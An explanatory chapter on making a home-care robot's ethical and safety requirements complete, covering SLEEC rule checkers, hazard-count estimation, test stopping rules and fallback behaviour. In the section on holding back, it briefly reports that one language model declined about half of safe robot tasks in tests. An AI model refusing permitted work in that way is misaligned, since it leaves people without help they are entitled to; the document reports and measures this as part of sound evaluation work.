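| Responsive, assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive, does not assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
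| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The revised rule is much better, but it needs a capability the robot did not have before. It also treats a confused person like anyone else who refuses. If a woman with a head injury tells the robot to go away because her late husband will be home soon, she counts as responsive and not assenting. The carer in the interview listened for whether the woman was making sense, and the rule would need another measure to capture that.

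### How the checkers work

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods of checking SLEEC rules. The first translates them into *tock-CSP*, a mathematical language that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. A special event, "tock", marks the passing of one unit of time. A program called FDR then examines pairs of rules. For the original smoke and fall rules, it could find a sequence like this, with one tock per minute:

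fall, no assent, tock, smoke alarm, tock, tock

At this point, the fall rule forbids a call, while the smoke rule requires one before another minute passes. The process is stuck, which reveals the conflict. The same method finds pairs in which one rule is *redundant*, meaning that any robot obeying the other rule also obeys this one.

People without technical training find the raw output hard to read. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain it and suggest repairs. Two groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per task to repair faulty rules. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four faults, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, each fixed two, even though they did the unaided task second and practice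 should have made it easier. But the study had only two groups and measured only whether the faults disappeared, and a conflict can also be removed by deleting a rule that matters, such as the one that protects the woman's wishes.

The second method considers the whole set of rules at once. A program called LEGOS translates them into logical formulas and searches for a *trace*, a sequence of timed events, that satisfies the formulas. It can look for four faults:

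| Fault | The program searches for a trace that... | There is a fault if... |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | triggers a rule and breaks none | no such trace exists |
| Redundancy | breaks one rule and obeys all the others | no such trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | achieves a stated purpose and breaks no rule | no such trace exists |
| Insufficiency | includes a stated harm and breaks no rule | such a trace exists |

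The search in the first row finds only rules that can never be obeyed once triggered. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another to keep them closed for 40. The smoke and fall rules have a *situational conflict*, meaning that they clash only in particular circumstances. To find such conflicts, the program looks for a history in which a rule is triggered when its response is already blocked. This method misses some conflicts that arise only later, when one rule forces an action that triggers another, so a clean result does not prove that no situational conflict exists.

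The unresponsive user is a case of over-restrictiveness. To find it, somebody has to state the purpose, for example that the robot calls for help within four minutes when a person is unresponsive on the floor, and also that an unresponsive person cannot assent. The second statement is a domain assumption, part of K in the relation K, S ⊢ R. Without it, the program could find a trace in which the woman is unconscious and assents, and it would report no fault.

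Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not follow them. Calinescu and colleagues also use tock-CSP to check a design for ALMI against its rules. In this design, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, and it takes five tocks to call for support. Because the user has assented, the rules allow at most four.

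### What the checks found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS on nine systems. For each system, a small team of technical and non-technical people, such as an engineer with a lawyer or a psychologist, wrote rules and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS then checked each system's rules in less than a minute.

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficient |
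|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cars giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Body sensors for patients | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency department triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Data-protection checker | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
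| Driver attention monitor | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **233** | **20** | **8** | **2** | **38** |

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules, without explaining the difference. The program also raised six false alarms, all about insufficiency, because people had described the harm too generally.

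By any of these counts, the program found faults that a human review had missed. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so reviewers could easily overlook them. As with HAZOP-UML, however, the share of faults the program finds is unknown because nobody had an independent list of them, and the people who wrote and judged the rules also co-wrote the study.

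The first version of the program also gave people too much information, because each diagnosis listed the value of every measure at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the list to the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. In a small trial, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor resolved problems faster with the shorter list.

A diagnosis is even more useful if people can see why each rule exists. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) automatically translate stakeholders' goals into SLEEC rules. In their example, a patient wearing body sensors switches to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to continue, and another forbids it. The team can trace the first rule to the goal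 of monitoring the patient's health and the second to the goal of following the patient's current consent. They can then discuss which goal should take priority instead of which rule to delete.

### Harms that somebody has to name

More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, in which a robot could obey every rule and still do something people had called undesirable. The teams mostly fixed faults by adding rules.

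To check for insufficiency, somebody must first describe the undesirable behaviour as a *concern*. For the home-care team, one concern might be that the woman refuses help and is still on the floor half an hour later without anyone having been called:

exists HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents while not CallEmergencySupport within 30 minutes

The revised ALMI rules do not prevent this. If she is responsive and refuses, they forbid a call for one minute and require nothing afterwards. The program would return a trace in which she falls, says no, and nothing else happens. The team could then add a rule that makes the robot ask again after five minutes, or ring the neighbour instead of the emergency service.

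The program checks whether the rules and one stated concern at a time can both hold, so without that concern it would not look for this trace. It cannot search for "anything bad" because the logic does not mark a night on the floor as worse than a late lunch. A team might write the concern after hearing the carer say that the woman always cancels her alarm, or a language model might suggest it, but somebody has to add it to the list.

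The vocabulary also limits which concerns can be written. Nobody can write a concern about leaving the woman undressed while the robot looks for a cardigan unless the team has defined measures or events for being undressed and for looking. A check that finds no insufficiency therefore shows another form of relative completeness, because it covers only the listed concerns as expressed in that vocabulary.

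Even a listed concern may need discussion. One question for Feng and colleagues' participants was whether it is bad that patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health. A doctor might worry about missing an emergency, while a patient might value the freedom. The program can show that the rules allow disconnection, but people have to decide whether the rules should allow it.

### A response for every input in every state

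Some gaps are easier to find because they do not depend on what anyone wants. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson, who later devised STPA, and colleagues worked on completeness criteria for control software. One central criterion is that the software must have a defined response to every possible input in every state, including when an expected input never arrives. When the response depends on conditions, at least one condition must always be true, and two conditions that lead to different responses should never be true at once.

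Suppose the home-care robot can be waiting, charging, carrying hot soup or speaking on the telephone. Its inputs are a fall, a smoke alarm, the word "stop", a low battery and silence after a question. That makes 20 combinations, which a team can go through in an hour. A general rule such as the smoke rule covers several combinations at once, but other combinations need more thought. If the robot is telling the neighbour about a fall when the smoke alarm goes off, it has to decide whether to hang up. If it is carrying soup when the woman says "stop", it should probably not let go of the bowl.

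The criterion also exposes a weakness in humanAssents, which can only be true or false. Speech recognition may pick up only a mumble, so the team has to decide how long the robot waits and what it does after that. Treating the mumble as "false" would trigger the prohibition on calling for help.

Leveson and colleagues also wanted requirements to cover software startup, which teams still neglect. Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET to check whether any robot could satisfy the requirements in each of six categories. In four categories, the checks failed at the first moment because the requirements lacked assumptions about the robot's starting state. For a home-care robot, this might mean nobody has specified what the robot should do if the carer switches it on while the woman is already on the floor.

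The same checks found a contradiction. One requirement required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately, while two others required it to use several kinds of input first. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a revision and ran the check again, but they do not report the result. Some of the other checks crashed or ran out of time.

A full table of states and inputs is complete only relative to the states and inputs it lists. For example, if the robot has no gas detector, the table has no column for a gas leak.

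### Numbers for vague words

The checkers treat a measure such as "undressed" as a plain fact, but the robot has to work out whether it is true. In a standard example, the robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse unless the user is highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, first rewrite the nested "unless" clauses as a chain of "if", "else if" and "else", because they consider "unless" ambiguous. They then use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

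In their example, the user scores each kind of clothing, giving 0.4 to a top, 0.5 to a skirt or trousers, 0.8 to nightwear, 1 to a dress and 0.1 to socks or a hat. The robot adds up the scores, counting each kind once, and treats her as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. It therefore opens the curtains if she is wearing a blouse and skirt (0.9), but not if she is wearing only a blouse and socks (0.5). Another woman could choose different scores, which suits a norm that varies between people.

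Distress is harder. The robot combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. With three levels for each, there are 81 combinations, and somebody has to label each one as low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot then calculates

distress = Σ (value × fit) / Σ fit

where "fit" is how well the current readings match each combination. If the result is above 0.6, the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

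In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635, which they interpret as high distress. But if only "medium" and "high" combinations apply, "medium" has 55% of the weight at 0.635, and "high" outweighs it only above 0.65. The robot would therefore expose her to the street on readings that look more like moderate distress.

The error is easy to correct because the threshold is written down. It is harder to tell whether heart rate and blood pressure measure distress at all. The woman may have a fast pulse because she has just climbed the stairs, or have normal readings when she is very upset. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with users. Before relying on such a score, a team could show carers recorded episodes, ask them in which ones they would call the person highly distressed, and compare their answers with the formula's scores.

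## Estimating what is still missing and deciding when to stop

Logical checks can show that the robot's rules cover every concern on the team's list, but not how many concerns the list is missing. The team can't count the missing concerns directly, but it can record new requirements, hazards and situations as they turn up and use that record to estimate how soon the next one will appear.

### When interviews stop adding anything

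Suppose the team interviews six carers and counts the new requirements each one adds: 18, 9, 5, 2, 1 and 0. Researchers call this levelling off *saturation* and often treat it as a reason to stop.

The flat curve shows only that another carer like the first six would probably add little. If all six work mornings for the same agency, a seventh who works nights might add eight requirements about dark hallways and a woman who wakes up confused. Asking every carer the same questions can also flatten the curve.

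Interviewing similar experts is less of a problem if the robot will only ever work with people like them. Morozova and colleagues, for example, whose transplant surgeons all worked at one hospital, suggest that their findings may be especially useful there. Otherwise, the team can test a flat curve by next interviewing someone different from the previous experts. If the curve jumps, the earlier interviews had covered only what morning carers say.

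### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate the number of hazards if two teams search for them separately.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 must be half of 60. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

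N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing.

Shared training can make this estimate much too low. Suppose the flat really has 100 hazards, and both teams took a safety course that covers 60 of them. The first team finds 40 of those 60 and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, as expected by chance. The formula again gives 60, which is the number of hazards the course covers. Neither team finds any of the other 40, so they believe they have missed ten hazards when they have missed 50.

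The course may also draw both teams' attention to the same items among the 60. If they find 25 hazards in common, the estimate drops to 48, and only three seem to be missing. Teams with different specialities have too few hazards in common, which raises the estimate. If nurses find 40 hazards, roboticists find 30 and only five match, the estimate is 240. That is probably too high, but at least people will keep looking.

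Software engineers have tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used inspections by professionals at a NASA centre. The inspectors had read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects each. The researchers formed every possible group of two, three or more inspectors per document and compared each group's estimate with the true number. These are the median errors for small groups:

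| What the model allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors are better than others (the Lincoln-Petersen type) | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are harder to find than others | −52% | −28% |

With an error of −45%, a document with 29 defects appears to have 16. Inspectors who had found 14 would think they were nearly finished.

Briand and colleagues advise using at least four inspectors and the *jackknife* formula, which allows for defects that are hard to find. In its simplest form, for k inspectors, the formula multiplies the number of defects that exactly one inspector found by (k − 1)/k and adds the result to the total number found. If four people find 50 hazards between them, 16 of which only one person noticed, the estimated total is 50 + 16 × ¾ = 62. With four or five inspectors, the jackknife's median error was low,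 although individual estimates still varied considerably. Correcting the estimates of smaller groups by their usual error did not work, because the error differed too much between documents.

In another cited study, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. A guess is harder for an outsider to check than a formula, but writing one down before doing the calculation takes little effort.

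Hazards add their own difficulty because someone has to decide whether "the robot stops halfway through a lift" and "the battery runs out" are the same entry. Counting them separately reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

### Situations seen only once

When prototypes start working under supervision, the team can sort their reports into types of situation. Suppose that after 1,000 reports, 25 types have occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is

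25 / 1,000 = 2.5%

To see why, imagine that the 1,000 reports had arrived in random order. The last report would have been new if its type occurred nowhere else among the 1,000, as is true of 25 of them. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like an ecologist's search for new species, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of reports. For 1,000 reports, this means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The error is usually smaller when most reports are of familiar types.

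The result also depends on how finely the team divides situations into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied sensors that recognise what their wearer is doing. In one public dataset, describing only the activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, with fewer examples of each. They estimated that, with a still finer description, about 95% of what a sensor would encounter belonged to types with fewer than five examples. "Woman on floor" may be familiar to the home-care robot while "woman on floor behind a closed door at night" is new, so the team has to decide which differences matter before it starts counting.

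The calculation does not include severity, so a new type counts the same whether it is an unfamiliar cushion or a gas leak. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by its consequences, but someone has to assign weights to types that nobody has seen.

A team that recalculates the figure every evening and stops on the first evening it looks good will tend to stop too early, because chance alone produces some good evenings. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with a method based on betting. In a simplified version with a tolerance of 10%, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each test without a new type of failure multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each new type multiplies it by 0.1. While the chance of a new type is 10% or more, the bet is at best fair, so the stake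 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Developers can therefore check the stake as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20, which takes 32 tests if nothing new appears. The full method spreads the stake over different bet sizes and starting times, so that the many discoveries of the first weeks do not wipe it out.

Li and colleagues tried it on session records from AI coding agents, which contained 538 types of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in ten would reveal a new type. Letting a cheaper automatic judge label most sessions reduced the required number of reliable labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

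### Tests without a failure

If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n trials without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

To show that the robot fails to call for help in fewer than 1% of falls, the team needs to see it handle 300 falls in a row correctly. If the woman falls twice a year, that would take 150 years in her flat, or one year in 150 flats like hers. The team can stage 300 falls much sooner, but then the result applies only to staged falls.

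The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death in that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit.

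These figures are valid only if the cars, the roads and the software stay the same throughout. A 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that they normally don't, but defends the calculation as a way to expose overoptimistic claims. Its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence engineers already had, since everyone who builds such a car takes precautions. A soft arm and a weak motor are similar precautions in a care robot.

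### Many rare surprises

Fixing each problem as it turns up works well only if the same problems keep coming back. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the self-driving car researcher Philip Koopman compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

| | A few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
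| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Much longer, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 repairs make the car barely safer. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed* because individually negligible events add up to most of the risk.

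The last row, which follows from Koopman's figures, suggests how to tell the two worlds apart. If almost every surprise in the log is the only one of its type, the Good-Turing estimate stays high even as the log grows. The team should then put less effort into individual repairs and more into protections that work whatever the cause.

Koopman's slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", but a later essay treats such a distribution as expected on open roads. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise may consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian is leaning on the pole of a stop sign, a car can stop and then drive on once the pedestrian has crossed. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Homes probably have heavy tails too, since the lamp cord through the pitcher's handle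 was also a new combination of ordinary things, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Coverage and the search for failures

Coverage measures show how much of a stated set the tests have reached. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applies such measures to more than 200,000 highway scenarios in ten categories. It reports that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions, but this completeness is only relative, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future work.

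Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, try to account for a missing category. They used software to sort three-second highway scenes into categories, then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenes one must collect to be 95% sure of seeing every category, including the imaginary one. This took roughly 30,000 scenes for a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and roughly 300,000 for 1 in 100,000, as the rule of three would suggest.

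For a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the number of scenes required depended on how finely the software sorted them. It was 3,853 with 64 types but 29,986 with 128, because the finer sorting created rare types. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of types. The calculation also allows for only one unknown type. If there were 100, each occurring once in 1,000 scenes, a collection of 3,000 scenes would miss about five of them.

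Simulators can produce far more scenes than a road or a flat, but most of them will be uneventful. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, makes this point in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which argues for smarter testing. Software can instead steer the simulation towards dangerous events. For example, it might run 1,000 simulated meals, keep the 100 in which the robot's arm came closest to the woman's face, and start new runs from small variations of those. If contact occurs only after four such rounds, its probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the team has needed a few thousand runs instead of a million. In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a more sophisticated method of this kind in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, which finds dangerous events and estimates how likely they are.

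Unlike a Good-Turing estimate, a simulation can take severity into account. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then adds up the results. But simulation tests only what people have thought of, as Koopman points out in his slides. If a simulated flat has no cords, a search will never find the lamp cord hazard.

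### A rule for stopping

ISO 21448, the standard on harm without a fault, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a stated criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes deriving a target for road tests from that criterion. The home-care team can do something similar by writing down, before it starts, what counts as a new type of situation, which harms are severe and how much uncertainty is acceptable. It could then stop looking and begin ordinary use when all of these conditions hold:

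1. The last three interviews changed no requirement, domain assumption or hazard, and the team chose at least one of those interviewees for being different from the rest.
2. At least four people have searched for hazards separately, and the jackknife estimate suggests that no more than 10% are missing.
3. In supervised trials, the team is 95% confident, by a method that allows repeated checking, that fewer than 1% of tasks will bring a new type of situation. This takes at least 300 tasks.
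4. For each severe harm, the robot has passed enough trials in a row to meet the limit set beforehand, and a search in simulation has left no known failure unrepaired.

Any new situation that could cause severe harm sends the team back to the hazard analysis, whatever the numbers are.

The percentages are only examples and are not very strict. A robot that does 20 tasks a day could meet the third condition and still encounter something new every five days, so it needs a safe way to respond when that happens. In a post for the University of York, Simon Burton recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as confidence grows. This team might start with a few flats without stairs or pets and apply the rule again before each extension.

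The rule assumes that the people searching for hazards do not all have the same blind spots, and that the trial flats resemble the ones where the robot will work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can protect against an event too rare to appear in the trials but bad enough to outweigh everything else. The rule also assumes that neither the robot nor its surroundings change. If the woman's grandson moves in and brings a dog, the 300 tasks no longer provide much evidence.

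## What the robot should do when its rules do not cover the situation

A home-care robot that passes every check but still meets something new every five days needs instructions for those new situations. The team cannot specify the situations in advance, but it can specify how the robot detects that its rules do not cover one, when it holds back, whom it asks, and what *fallback* it uses. A fallback is what the robot does when its normal behaviour no longer applies or when it cannot show that behaviour to be safe.

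### Noticing the gap

Some gaps are easy to detect because the robot leaves a limit that somebody wrote down. Osborne and Hawkins's parcel robot, for example, can measure the light and compare it with its limit of 11 lux. Things that nobody listed are harder to detect. Ordinary image software has to pick a label from a fixed list, so it may label a mobility scooter as a chair with high confidence.

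*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes software with an extra category for unknown objects, tested on kinds of object that never appeared in training. Sensors can also fail, and combining a faulty camera with a working laser scanner can give worse results than using the scanner alone. Mohan's software estimates how much to trust the camera. Under sensor failure, it lost 1.2 percentage points on a standard score, while a strong competitor lost about 5.

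An "unknown" label identifies strange objects, but not strange arrangements of familiar objects, such as a lamp cord through a pitcher's handle. The specification may therefore fail to cover a scene even when nothing in it is marked unknown.

A robot can also discover a gap while planning, when the facts it knows are not enough to reach the goal. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a planner called HUME that turns the missing facts into guesses and checks them. When someone asks for a zero-sugar drink, it works like this:

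1. The planner compares the request with what it knows, and finds that it has no drink and no notion of which drinks contain sugar.
2. A language model proposes hypotheses, such as "there is a drink in the fridge" and "it is zero-sugar", and states what the robot must do to check each one. It has to open the fridge for the first and hold the drink for the second.
3. The planner treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. Actions that rely on an unknown one carry a high cost, so the plan usually puts the checks first.
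4. If a check fails, the language model proposes something else.

In a real home, the robot took a drink from the fridge, found it was the wrong kind, and then located the right one on the kitchen island. Another robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. It guessed that the "+" button added 10 seconds, saw the display rise by 5, and corrected its plan. Without checking the display, it would have pressed the button four times and added only 20 seconds.

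HUME plans as though every check will succeed, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge can make it too optimistic when a mistake is dangerous. Pressing a button to see what it does is fine with a microwave timer, but not with a gas hob. HUME also investigates a missing idea only if the request mentions it. A request for a "zero-sugar" drink leads the robot to look into sugar, but "bring me my tea" gives it no reason to check whether the tea is scalding. Finally, HUME assumes the task is possible, so it keeps looking until it runs out of attempts.

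### Holding back

Some requests are impossible or unclear, and the right response is not to carry them out as they stand. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether models recognise such requests. They took 1,250 pictures from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions in eight categories:

| Category | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Give me the rubber duck (there is none) | 1,250 |
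| Ambiguous object | Move the wooden block (there are several) | 420 |
| Too little information | Move that over there (nobody is pointing) | 1,246 |
| Personal taste | Hand me my favourite drink | 242 |
| Physically impossible | Put the keyboard inside the cup | 50 |
| Missing ability | Does the orange smell bad? | 1,067 |
| Contradiction | Give me the red block without touching it | 837 |
| False premise | Turn off the monitor (it is off) | 957 |

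The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google made for robots, held back on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B came last with 9.2%. Across the six, models held back in 41.3% of cases with a missing object but only 2.6% of cases with an ambiguous one. When there were several blocks, they picked one. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 hold back less often, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to find a way around the problem.

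Two models did much better when Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt to say that holding back was acceptable and to include an example from each category. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER rose from 18.2% to 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise most of these problems, but by default they treated the task as producing a plan.

These figures should be read with care because the robot should hold back on every instruction in the benchmark, so one that refused everything would score 100%. Some of the responses counted as failures also look reasonable. The benchmark counts planning to search for an out-of-view object as an error, but that is how HUME found the drink. It would probably also count picking up the red block with tongs as an error.

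Newer models can instead be too cautious. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 held back on about half of the safe tasks. A team therefore has to measure both how often its robot acts when it should not and how often it holds back needlessly, using the same prompt for both.

### Asking, with a guarantee

When its rules do not cover the situation, the robot can ask a person for help instead of guessing or refusing to act. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one and a metal one that could start a fire.

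The KnowNo system has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It then reads the probability that the model gives each option. To decide which options to keep, it uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases.

Suppose the team has nine earlier requests with known right answers and wants the robot to keep the right option at least 80% of the time, so the permitted miss rate ε is 20%.

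1. For each earlier request, the team notes the probability that the model gave to the right answer. From highest to lowest, these might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12.
2. With N cases, the threshold is the k-th highest of these values, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up if necessary. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.30.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.
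4. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

If the model assigns the plastic bowl a score of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both remain options and the robot asks which one to use. If the woman wants her blue cup and the model assigns that cup 0.85, the robot fetches it.

The method works because a new request from the same source, when ranked with the nine old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Its right answer falls below the threshold only if the request takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 20% of the time. This holds even with a poor model, though a poor model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in a set of kitchen tasks, the share of correct plans stayed at about 87%, but the robot needed help on 86% of requests instead of 67%.

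In practice, the method used 400 labelled cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. It also tightened the threshold to allow for an unlucky choice of cases. For tasks with several steps, it scores each past case by its least certain step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but it knew only some of those tastes. It completed 74% of the tasks correctly, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked questions. But it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials.

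The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its physical execution, and in the kitchen tasks the robot completed only 76% of what it attempted. It also assumes that people answer faithfully. Most importantly, it assumes that new requests resemble the old ones, which may not be true in a situation that nobody foresaw. The fifth option helps only if the model detects that something is missing from its list.

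Conformal prediction has since spread to other parts of robotics. For example, the warning system on Feldman and colleagues' drone uses the same kind of threshold. Planners that generate their own hypotheses do not yet use it. Models do not yet assign reliable probabilities to facts they have just proposed, so Xiao and colleagues used only "true", "false" and "unknown" and named calibration as a next step.

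### Why stopping can do harm

A robot needs a safe way to behave while it waits for an answer. In the car industry, a *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. For many machines, the obvious way to reach this state is to brake as hard as possible.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, tried this with a robot arm carrying an open container of water. They triggered an emergency stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second. With a controller that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water's surface tilted by 22.3 degrees and the water spilled. With their controller, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the surface tilted by 5.3 degrees, just over the 5 degrees they had allowed. If the arm had braked evenly in both stops,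 it would have travelled roughly 3.5 centimetres further in the gentler one.

Their controller treats the water as a pendulum that swings when the container speeds up or slows down. Twenty times a second, it works out the quickest stop over the next two seconds that keeps the tilt within the limit, so a plan is ready when the alarm comes. The pendulum's length depends on the container and how full it is. The tilt reached 8.1 degrees when the researchers deliberately set the length 50% too long, but only 1.8 degrees when they set it 50% too short, in a stop that took 0.99 seconds. A team that is unsure about the cup should therefore underestimate the length, although this is based on a single test motion.

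The controller also assumes that the arm may move in any direction while it brakes and that every direction is equally dangerous. That assumption is false beside the woman's chair.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi caused harm by moving instead of staying put. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump because it clears the road, but it relies on the domain assumption that nobody is under the car, which the software did not check.

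No single fallback is safe everywhere, so the home-care robot needs one for each kind of thing it may be doing:

| The robot is... | If it freezes... | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| carrying soup past the woman | the soup may land on her | Slow down smoothly and put the bowl on the nearest clear surface |
| holding a sleeve with her arm in it | she is caught and may lose her balance | Let go and draw back slowly |
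| standing in the bathroom doorway | the carer cannot get in | Back out into the hall |
| telephoning about a fall | nobody comes | Keep calling, whatever else has failed |

Each row adds entries to the list of domain assumptions. The first, for example, requires a clear surface within reach.

### Two tests for a fallback

Tsai and colleagues propose two tests that the robot should keep passing while it works. It passes the first, *protection validity*, if the constraints it is following still express the safety requirement, given its surroundings and what has happened so far. It passes the second, *protection viability*, if it still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

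Suppose the robot carries an empty bowl down the hall, then a full one, and a guest steps out in front of it. If it still follows only the rule for an empty bowl, "do not touch anyone", it can obey that rule and throw soup over the guest, which is a failure of validity. If its constraints account for the soup but it is going too fast to stop both in time and gently, the failure is one of viability. To avoid this, it has to slow down before anyone appears.

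The Cruise taxi failed the validity test. It could have responded safely by staying where it was, but its picture of the situation did not include the woman.

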